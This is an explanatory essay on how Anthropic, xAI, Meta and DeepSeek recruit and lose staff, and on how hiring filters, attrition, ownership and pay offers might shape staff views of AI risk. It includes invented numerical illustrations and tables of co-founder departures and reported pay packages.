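# How speed-first and non-Western AI labs choose their staff, and what that does to views of risk

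## Hiring filters, mission screening and shared views of risk

An AI lab is a company, or a unit inside one, that trains large artificial intelligence models. People who work in these labs disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, through misuse or loss of human control. Others think this is unlikely, or that worrying about it distracts from building useful products. The labs also recruit differently. Anthropic asks applicants about their commitment to its safety mission, xAI wants people who will work with extreme intensity, Meta made very large offers to established researchers, and DeepSeek prefers young people who trained in China. One hypothesis is that the way a lab hires explains what its staff believe, but other explanations fit the same facts.

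A *hiring filter* is any rule, habit or inducement that makes some kinds of people more likely than others to join a lab. Interview questions, salaries and a reputation for long hours all count. *Mission screening* is a filter by which a lab chooses candidates partly for sharing its stated purpose, such as making advanced AI safe. One would expect it at a *safety-branded lab*, a developer that presents safety as a main reason for its existence. A *speed-first lab* is one whose leaders publicly put the pace of building ahead of other aims when they hire and organise. Both labels describe how a company presents itself, and a safety-branded lab's account of its own motives needs as much checking as anyone else's.

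### Where the labs stand in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the chief example of a safety-branded lab. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

xAI, the company Elon Musk set up to build the Grok models, is the plainest speed-first case. It is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as a group that goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The group's Grok 4.7 came out in September, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

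Meta released its most capable models on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) pitches them as agents that carry out personal and professional tasks for users.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised nearly $16 billion in a recent funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The lab is also expanding its team rapidly, according to a Chinese press report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

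### Mission screening at Anthropic

Anthropic makes a good baseline because both the company and outsiders have openly described its hiring filter. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells applicants that AI could bring unprecedented risks to humanity as well as unprecedented benefits. It lists seven principles, the last of which is to put the mission first, and calls the mission the final arbiter of its decisions. For policy, operations and business posts, it wants "a genuine interest in the mission". The wording is milder for technical posts, where candidates are told that interviewers will ask what motivates them. About half the technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI.

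A page like this filters out some people before they apply. Someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly learns that future colleagues talk that way, and may apply elsewhere. The benefits also appeal to some people more than others. Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant, which is worth nothing to someone who plans to keep all of it. But salaries run as high as $850,000 before equity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, and pay that high attracts people with no particular view of risk.

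Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives an outside account, based on applicants, former employees and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers. Every Anthropic candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced. One Blind user admitted to the interviewer that they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

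Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company had this kind of interview from its first day. The stock question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that it was not part of the process in their time, and posts on Blind place it in 2025.

So the filter exists, but it is much harder to say how strong it is. The Decoder reports that a candidate who fails the culture interview has almost no chance of the job, but the share who fail is not public, and if nearly everyone passes, the interview filters very little. Candidates can also prepare. Some spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, and anyone who follows the trade press now knows which answer to give about the stock.

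Another problem with the stock question is that it is about money rather than danger. A candidate might think catastrophe very unlikely and still accept losing a fortune, out of loyalty or indifference to wealth, while another might be terrified of AI and also want to be rich. So even at the lab best known for mission screening, part of the screening may select for a temperament that often accompanies worry about AI, and only indirectly for the worry itself. Axios reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Dario Amodei, the lab's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If that is true, even the lab's own leader has doubts about the screening.

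The company's audience also matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found only brief mention of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. He complains that the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Some flatness is normal, since lawyers write prospectuses for investors. But Anthropic writes its careers page for recruits, and there is no good reason to assume that the recruits' version is the sincere one. It also isn't clear that the company's cautious decisions have cost it anything overall. It lost government contracts after refusing the US military unrestricted use of its technology, but Axios points out that the Claude app then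 rose to first place in the US app charts. While caution is good for business, an interviewer will struggle to tell applicants who believe in the mission from those who see a good investment.

### What it means for staff to agree

*Internal consensus on risk* is how far a lab's staff agree on how likely and how serious harm from AI is, and on what the lab should do about it. The definition includes the lab's response because two engineers may both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, yet one wants to stop building while the other wants to win the race so that nobody worse does.

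The average view of risk among staff, the spread of views around that average, and the willingness of staff to voice dissent need to be measured separately, because a hiring filter can change any one of them without changing the others. Suppose five people apply to a lab with three vacancies, and they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%.

- If the lab hires the people at 0, 20 and 40, the average is 20% and the views span 40 points.
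- If it dislikes extremes and hires those at 10, 20 and 30, the average is still 20% but the span halves.
- If it likes worriers and hires those at 20, 30 and 40, the span is the same 20 points as in the previous case, and the average rises to 30%.

Suppose the lab had picked the same staff, at 0, 20 and 40, because none of them ever contradicts a manager. The average and the spread would be unchanged, but nobody in the lab would tell the boss when he or she was wrong. An outsider who listened for disagreement would hear none and might mistake the silence for consensus.

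A confidential poll, such as Anthropic's of its own staff's expectations of AI, can measure the average and spread of views on the questions it covers, but it cannot show who would speak up in a meeting. Public statements identify some of the people willing to speak but reveal very little about everyone else. Mission screening does not necessarily make staff conform. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly expect candidates to think critically about Anthropic, so the same interview could both raise the average level of worry among staff and bring in people who like to argue.

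### Four routes from hiring to consensus

The numbers below are invented to show how large an effect each route could have, and they describe no real lab. For simplicity, suppose that every applicant is either worried about AI risk or not, and that 20% are worried.

The most direct route is choosing for a belief. Say the lab hires worried applicants at three times the rate of the others. If a share *p* of applicants is worried and the lab favours them by a factor *k*, the worried share of hires is

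*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.2 and *k* at 3, the share after filtering is 0.6 divided by 1.4, or 43%. With a neutral filter, where *k* is 1, the share stays at 20%, the same as among applicants.

A lab can also change the worried share of its hires without mentioning risk, by selecting for a trait that correlates with worry about it. For example, if a lab hires only people willing to work every weekend, and 20% of unworried applicants are willing but only 10% of worried ones, then *k* is one half and the worried share of hires drops to 11%. Whether working habits and views of risk are linked is an empirical question. If they aren't, even a very strict filter on working habits won't change the worried share.

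Alternatively, the lab may draw on a different pool of applicants. If only 5% of applicants are worried about risk, a neutral filter will mean that about 5% of hires are too. Favouring worried applicants threefold at interview would raise that share to only 14%. The lab would have to favour them almost fivefold to match a lab that has no preference but hires from a pool where 20% are worried. A university's curriculum, a country's press or the language in which people discuss AI safety could all matter more than interview questions.

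The remaining route is uneven attrition, in which staff with different views leave at different rates. If a lab starts with 100 employees, 20 of them worried, and each year loses 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others without replacing them, about 10 worried and 65 unworried people would remain after two years. The worried share would fall from 20% to 13%, even though the lab hired without bias. If the lab replaced every leaver from the original applicant pool, the share would still fall to 14%. With the same departure rates and no replacements, the mission-screened lab's worried share would fall from 43% to 31% over two years.

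Attrition could equally run the other way, with unworried staff leaving for better pay. All of xAI's original co-founders except Musk had left by June 2026, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), but that count does not show whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed. Retention figures do not show this either. Growth complicates the picture further, because in a lab that doubles in a year, at least half the staff came through the latest version of the hiring filter, whatever the older employees think.

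The share of employees who worry about risk roughly measures the average view. The spread of views behaves differently, as shown by how often two employees picked at random would disagree about whether to worry.

| Invented case | Share of staff worried | Chance that two staff disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filter, 20% pool | 20% | 32% |
| Worried applicants favoured threefold | 43% | 49% |
| Filter on weekend work | 11% | 20% |
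| Neutral filter, 5% pool | 5% | 10% |
| Neutral filter, 20% pool, after two years of uneven attrition | 13% | 23% |

The lab that screens for worry ends up the most divided, because screening moves its staff from a clear majority towards an even split. The lab with the 5% pool has the strongest consensus. It never asked anyone about risk, yet nearly all its staff agree that there is little to worry about. Labs can therefore have shared views without screening for them. Mission screening produces near-unanimity only if it is much stricter than threefold, or if the pool was already worried.

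### Rival explanations

If someone showed that Anthropic's staff worry about AI more than xAI's do, hiring would be one of six possible explanations, and the evidence for it would have to be weighed against each of the other five.

**The leader's own views.** A chief executive who fears AI may add a mission interview, fund safety teams and talk about danger at staff meetings. The interview and staff concern about AI would then be correlated even if the interview had no effect. Liang has personally set DeepSeek's direction. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes him repeatedly assuring investors of a commitment to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Separating the leader's effect from the filter's requires a lab that changed its filter while keeping the same leader. Anthropic's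 stock question may be such a case, if the former employees remember correctly, and comparing staff who joined before and after the change would be informative.

**Ownership.** According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, while a company of the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Liang kept control of DeepSeek in its June funding round. Its later investors include Tencent and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, according to the registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Owners like these may want different things from a lab, regardless of who works there. Staff are often owners too. SpaceX's listing made more than 4,400 current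 and former employees millionaires on paper, according to 凤凰网, and people with that much at stake have a motive to think well of the company's plans. Anthropic's employees will receive a class of share that votes on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance stockholders' profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The other labs are subject to different rules, and Chinese and American staff face different limits on what they can safely say in public. The law may therefore affect how much dissent outsiders hear without changing what staff believe.

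A lab that is behind has reason to hurry, whoever it employs. SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, for $60 billion in August. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a story in The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told the new staff xAI had "fallen behind". By November, Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent SpaceX's computing power, according to *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Labs that are ahead also face pressure to hurry. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with the company itself warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't.

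A lab's choice of product can also shape how its staff see risk. 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse* summarises an interview in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that Meta's advantage lay in personal AI for its 3.5 billion daily users, not in coding. Engineers who work on a consumer assistant may come to think of risk as a matter of privacy and reliability, whatever they believed when they joined.

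New employees pick up opinions as well as technical skills from their colleagues. This is especially plausible at Anthropic, where half the technical staff joined without a background in machine learning and may have learned much of what they know about AI from colleagues. But they may just as easily have arrived with firm views on its dangers, since people can read about those without ever training a model. A lab could find out which by asking recruits for their views in their first week and again a year later.

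## How xAI hires for intensity and removes staff

Elon Musk's best-known staff filter was an ultimatum to existing employees. On 16 November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, he emailed its staff that the company would have to be "extremely hardcore", with long hours at high intensity. Employees had until 5 p.m. the next day to commit on an online form or take three months' severance pay, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tells Staff Accept ‘Hardcore’ Twitter or Leave in Email* (2022). O’Sullivan and Duffy reported in *Elon Musk gives ultimatum to Twitter employees* that the new Twitter would also be "much more engineering-driven".

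An ultimatum like this selects for more than enthusiasm. A parent of small children or someone with another offer had good reason to take the money, while an engineer whose visa depended on the job had good reason to stay, whatever they thought of Musk. International Business Times reported that by then Musk had laid off nearly 3,700 people and fired several engineers who criticised him on Twitter or in the company's internal chat. The people who remained had therefore been selected for accepting long hours and not criticising Musk, neither of which had anything to do with AI.

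Musk founded xAI the following year. In March 2025 it merged with X, formerly Twitter, which put the employees who had stayed after the ultimatum in the same company as the AI lab's staff. The word "hardcore" doesn't appear on xAI's careers page, but xAI does require each applicant to write a "statement of exceptional work". Musk's email had used the same adjective, warning Twitter's staff that only exceptional performance would count as a pass.

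### What xAI asks of applicants

According to xAI's *Careers* page, technical staff read each applicant's statement and CV. Applicants then have a short screening interview, followed by technical interviews. The company makes offers to people who show "exceptional skills and mindset", but the page doesn't define the mindset.

xAI's undated job advert *Exceptional Software Engineer (London)* describes the applicant's statement as the most important part of the application. The company wants to hear about feats such as fixing a critical fault under an impossible deadline, rescuing a failing project or company, or doing something most people thought couldn't be done. Candidates need no background in machine learning. In May 2026, Musk invited engineers and physicists to email only three or so bullet points showing exceptional ability (The American Bazaar, 2026). Anthropic also hires people from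 outside machine learning, so the practice is not unique to speed-first labs.

The process looked much the same in 2024. In an advert for a supercomputing engineer, xAI told applicants to expect an initial interview of up to an hour and then four technical ones, and said that it had no recruiters. By February 2026 it was hiring recruiters. xAI's *Technical Recruiter* (2026) asked for people who would work with "intensity" and learn what motivates candidates, largely so that they could persuade the best ones to accept. At Anthropic, by contrast, an interviewer asks about motives to help decide whether to make an offer.

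Exponent, a firm that coaches candidates, says xAI's first call is the closest the company's hiring process comes to discussing character, but warns that the call doesn't go deep on values. One candidate for a platform team was referred to the safety team after that call because their experience suited it better. If that is typical, xAI staffs even its safety work by skill rather than concern about risk, but this is only one anecdote.

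The company also tried to change what its staff call themselves. In July 2025 an xAI employee, Aditya Gupta, advertised on X for "researchers and engineers". Musk replied that the distinction disguised a two-tier system and that xAI was dropping it that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote, and called "researcher" a relic of academia, according to The American Bazaar. Gupta then posted a correction asking for "solid engineers".

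The change was smaller than it sounds, because Musk dropped the word "researcher" without removing a job grade. xAI had already told applicants in *Applied AI Engineer & Researcher* (2024) that engineers and researchers shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". A year after Musk's post, the company's careers page still described a team of "researchers, engineers, and builders". The post may still have put off people who think of themselves as scientists, but whether such people worry more about AI than engineers do is a separate question.

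### Reorganisation and departures

Wayt's *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI* links Musk's closer interest in the lab during 2025 to frequent reorganisations, demotions and firings. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that xAI also laid off at least 500 generalist tutors, who annotate Grok's training data, while advertising other jobs.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. About a week later two of the lab's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were leaving. On 11 February Musk told a staff meeting that he had divided xAI into four groups. One would work on the chatbot and its voice, one on coding and one on video. The fourth, Macrohard, would try to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).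 He said he had reorganised the company "to improve speed of execution" and that this had meant parting with some people. Curry pointed out in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (2026) that Musk did not say who had resigned and who had lost their job.

The next month, Musk sent in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to carry out an audit, and they dismissed several employees over the quality of their work, according to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). Musk blamed co-founder Guodong Zhang for problems with the coding product and stripped him of his main duties, and Zhang left, according to The Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders*. By 28 March, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Some accounts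 count 12 founders because they include Musk.

The table below combines those reports with Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026).

| Co-founder | Left | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | None given |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
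| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | None given |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Tension over demands for better models |
| Toby Pohlen | By mid-March 2026 | None given; had just taken over Macrohard |
| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | None given |
| Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | Blamed by Musk for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | None given |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | None given |

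These accounts give no reason for six of the eleven departures, and someone who left because of a health problem or for a new fund could hold almost any opinion about AI. Ba's exit has the clearest connection with safety, because he had led the lab's safety efforts as well as its research, but the reported quarrel was about the models' performance.

In mid-March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He apologised to the talented people xAI had turned down. He and a colleague, Baris Akis, were going through old interview records and contacting promising candidates, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Was Built Wrong and Announces New Hiring Push*. Musk thought xAI had rejected many of the exceptional people it set out to find, and his view is useful evidence about the hiring process because he had the most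 reason to defend it. The review also gave two people at the top a second say over decisions that the lab had left largely to its engineers.

By May, over 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since the acquisition, Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. That total includes layoffs, firings and resignations, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta*, so it doesn't show how many chose to leave. In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer who had been at SpaceX since 2021, took over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. He replaced a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

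### Hiring by acquisition

Musk also got engineers from Cursor. xAI first poached two of the company's employees, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. In April SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it, and in August it completed the purchase, which brought in the whole workforce at once. Cursor's managers had picked these people to build a coding tool, so xAI's statement of exceptional work presumably played no part in who arrived.

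A buyer can still influence who stays and what they learn. Pearl, again citing The Information, reported that 45 people had left Cursor since April, although its total headcount had grown. It is hard to say whether 45 is a lot without knowing how many people worked there in April. SpaceX urged the newcomers to visit its Silicon Valley offices and read *Liftoff*, a book about the company's desperate early days. If Cursor's engineers come to share Musk's attitudes, what they learned after the purchase will explain it better than how they were hired.

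Musk has since been blunt with his AI engineers. In November the New York Times reported that he had told staff the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, Musk used a group chat with hundreds of engineers to share data on how far behind the company was. In August he had briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Each week he made some of the engineers justify their use of GPUs, the expensive chips that train and run AI models. He warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was losing could be fired, and he called such waste a betrayal of the team.

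A rule like that affects which projects people propose. An engineer who wants chips can more easily make a case each week for improving the next release than for pursuing an idea that may prove useful in two years or checking whether a model behaves dangerously. The report contains no evidence that Musk has called safety testing a waste, but engineers have to guess what he would call waste, and they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

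### What "loyalty" could mean

Calling wasted chips a betrayal treats a budget problem as a question of loyalty. Loyalty can mean devotion to Musk, willingness to work very long hours, or agreement with his views on AI, and an employee can have one without the others. For example, an engineer who dislikes Musk might still work every weekend for the shares.

The strongest evidence of selection for intensity concerns long hours. Musk explicitly asked for them at Twitter. xAI is vaguer with applicants: it mentions urgency and work ethic, but also says on its careers page that staff "work hard but avoid burnout". Much of the selection probably happens later, when people who can't keep up the pace leave. Robert Keele, xAI's top lawyer, left in August 2025 and mentioned not seeing his two toddlers enough, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head*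 (2025). The Next Web reported that insiders blamed the later loss of senior engineers on a combination of burnout and Musk's management style.

The evidence that Musk values personal loyalty comes from firings and promotions rather than hiring. He dismissed critics at Twitter. At xAI he sent people from his other companies to audit the staff, and put one of them in charge of a large team. This could be favouritism, or he may trust engineers whose work he has watched for years, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator", stayed longer than nearly all the other co-founders but also left.

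The firing of an xAI engineer in January 2026 seems better explained by secrecy than by disloyalty. According to IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, he had talked in public about how the lab worked, including a rebuild of its main production systems by one person with about 20 AI agents. He praised the agents, but many companies would object to even a loyal employee disclosing that much.

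xAI's job adverts demand more agreement with Musk's views than its reputation suggests. *Member of Technical Staff*, published under the lab's current name, SpaceXSI, lists as its first "basic qualification" a belief that truth-seeking AI is "the most important and challenging problem". Read literally, that is a stricter mission screen than Anthropic's wording for technical posts. xAI has also advertised for tutors who can spot "ideological capture" in Grok's answers, which would be hard to do without some shared idea of what counts as ideology. On an application form for a safety job, xAI asked candidates to name the most urgent problem in AI safety.

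Musk also has a reason to care what his employees think. In August, he told SpaceX staff that Grok would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs", according to Fortune (2026).

Even so, the belief requirement probably filters out very few people. Nearly every applicant can agree that AI should seek the truth, and the interviews that follow are almost entirely technical. Agreeing also reveals little about an applicant's view of risk, since someone who wants an honest chatbot could put the chance of catastrophe at zero or at 50%. A lab full of people who agreed with Musk would not be relaxed about the danger either, since he reportedly told Cursor's staff that AI will become too advanced for humanity to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first.

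### How departures could change the mix of views

Musk and some of his former staff explain the departures differently. Musk told a staff meeting in February that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* reports that two former employees told The Verge the problems included Grok's sexual content and a neglect of safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, before he could present them to its leaders as planned.

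None of these sources is neutral. Musk was preparing to sell SpaceX shares to the public and needed the exits to look orderly. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters, and Kim has a case to win. Wu and Ba both spoke warmly of xAI when they left, but as founders they may hold shares in a company that is about to go public, which would give them a financial reason to be polite.

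The two accounts could also both be true. Suppose an engineer keeps arguing that a model needs another month of testing. The engineer would call this caution, but a manager who cares about speed would see a slow employee. If xAI removes slow people, and worried people are slower on average, it will lose worried people without anyone intending it.

Such uneven attrition could be small each time and still add up. If 20% of an invented lab's staff are worried at the start, and each reorganisation costs it 20% of the worried staff and 10% of the others, then after *n* rounds

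ratio of worried to unworried staff = (20 / 80) × (0.8 / 0.9)ⁿ.

One round of cuts lowers the share of worried staff from 20% to 18%, a change nobody would notice. After six rounds, the share is 11%. But if worried staff and the rest leave at the same rate, the share stays at 20% however many people the lab fires.

xAI's way of hiring could reinforce any shift. Its technical staff assess the applications, so the people who survive each round choose the next recruits. If they favour people who think as they do, a bias that began with departures will spread to hiring, with no change to the adverts or the interview steps.

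Dismissals can also silence people who stay, because an engineer who has seen colleagues fired after an argument may keep a worry private. Silencing people takes far fewer firings than changing the average view among staff. One well-known case might be enough, and Kim's allegation could have this effect whether or not it is true, as long as his former colleagues believe it.

It is unclear whether staff who worried about safety left xAI at a higher rate than their colleagues. Former employees' accounts suggest that some left at least partly over safety. But the firings with a reported cause were mostly for poor performance, and Meta was among the most active recruiters of the people who left. Someone who quit because xAI was too careless might have been expected to look first at a lab that promotes itself as safety-focused.

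## How Meta recruited established researchers with very large pay offers

xAI advertises jobs and sorts through whoever applies. In 2025 Meta worked the other way round, choosing the people it wanted and then trying to persuade them to leave their employers. This is *star recruitment*, which means hiring a short list of established researchers by name, usually with very large pay offers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned to it after the company's Llama 4 model met what Paoli (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars*, called a cool reception from consumers and critics.

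### The list and the approaches

Zuckerberg spent days reading technical papers to find candidates. He and two Meta executives used a group chat called "Recruiting Party" to discuss hundreds of people and whether each would prefer an email, a text or a WhatsApp message. These details come from a Wall Street Journal story, which iTiger reposted as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*. Zuckerberg wanted a team of about 50. OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Leads AI Recruitment Blitz Armed With $100 Million Pay Packages* reports that he wrote to hundreds of people himself. He met potential recruits at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and sometimes visited them at their homes with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

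Zuckerberg was also willing to spend money on a company to recruit the person who ran it. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels the data that developers use to train models, and Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Wang is not a computer scientist, so Meta's most expensive recruit was not an established researcher. Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a start-up. When that failed, it hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and agreed to buy the venture capital firm the two had founded.

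On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that all of this would become Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. Wang would lead the new organisation, with Friedman in charge of products and applied research. The memo named 11 other recruits. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* also gives seven from OpenAI, though Paoli counted five.

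Meta initially had less success with Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded in late 2024. Murati refused to sell the company, so Meta approached a co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, who had previously spent 11 years at Meta. He declined but joined a few months later. The start-up said he left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. In spring 2026 Meta hired five of the start-up's founding members, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

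### What Meta offered

The public argument over money began when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering many OpenAI staff "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year" (quoted in Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*). WIRED later reported offers of up to $300 million over four years. The largest would average $75 million a year, about 180 times what the median Meta employee earned in 2024.

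The table lists the main figures and the replies to them, drawn from Gerut, Siegler, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* and Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

| Who got the offer | Reported amount | Where the figure came from | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | $100 million signing bonuses | Altman | Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman "dishonest" |
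| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues at OpenAI's Zurich office | $100 million signing bonus | Several press reports | Beyer called it "fake news" |
| Top recruits | Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said such statements were false |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | None reported |
| Matt Deitke, aged 24 | $250 million over four years | New York Times | Meta declined to comment |
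| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal | Stone called it "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Everyone quoted had a reason to misstate the pay figures. A commenter on X suggested that Altman had named $100 million so that anyone with a smaller offer would feel underpaid, and Beyer replied that it was a brilliant move. Bosworth was addressing Meta employees, nearly all of whom earned far less than the newcomers and might have resented them. Zuckerberg said many of the figures were inaccurate but admitted paying a premium for the best people.

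The denials are narrower than they sound. Bosworth objected that the money wasn't a signing bonus and that Meta wasn't offering it to everyone. According to WIRED, he also told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation. There is therefore good evidence that a few people were offered packages of roughly that size, but not that they were offered signing bonuses that large. A researcher did tell The Information that friends had been offered cash bonuses of between $10 million and $99 million.

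Whether $100 million comes as a bonus or a package greatly affects who is likely to accept it, though Siegler thinks the distinction hardly matters. Anyone willing to change jobs once can collect a cash bonus, but Meta's stock grants often depend on performance and may take more than four years to pay out in full, so they appeal most to people who expect to stay and think the company will do well.

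### What the offers selected for

Meta cared most about a researcher's proven record. In a memo printed by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg introduced recruits by what they had built. Trapit Bansal helped create OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Shuchao Bi co-created a voice mode for ChatGPT's underlying model, and Huiwen Chang co-created that model's image generator. The record did not have to be long, though. Deitke had dropped out of the University of Washington and built a chatbot called Molmo at a Seattle research institute.

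Some of what these researchers know is not in their papers. One researcher called it "tribal knowledge" in a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, and the newspaper described it as almost impossible to replicate. It presumably includes which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. The same passage describes researchers from rival labs sharing group houses in San Francisco and discussing papers there. If they pick up technical ideas from their housemates, they may well pick up opinions about AI risk too, regardless of who employs them.

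Recruits also had to be willing to move, and money was only part of the attraction. Zuckerberg said that having "the most compute per researcher" helped Meta attract the best people. Compute is the processing power that researchers need to train models and run experiments, and even a rich lab has to ration it. He also promised recruits in the core team, TBD Lab, a flat structure without deadlines from above, which he likened to a group science project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). Musk, by contrast, made engineers justify their chips every week.

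None of these accounts describes Meta asking a recruit about the dangers of AI. If the recruiting drive changed the mix of views at Meta, it did so indirectly, through the kind of people who accept such offers or the labs they came from.

### Arrivals and departures since 2025

In August 2025 Meta divided the new organisation into four groups and dissolved its previous AGI division. TBD Lab would build the large models. The other three were a product research team, an infrastructure group and FAIR, Meta's older research lab, whose leader Yann LeCun now reported to Wang, according to The Decoder.

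Some people left almost at once. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Ethan Knight quit TBD Lab within weeks of joining, and that Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organisation. Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT whom Zuckerberg had put in charge of the research agenda, reportedly threatened to leave too. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, but some of these were long-serving Meta employees who moved to OpenAI, so their departures are weak evidence about the new recruits. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that such exits were normal.

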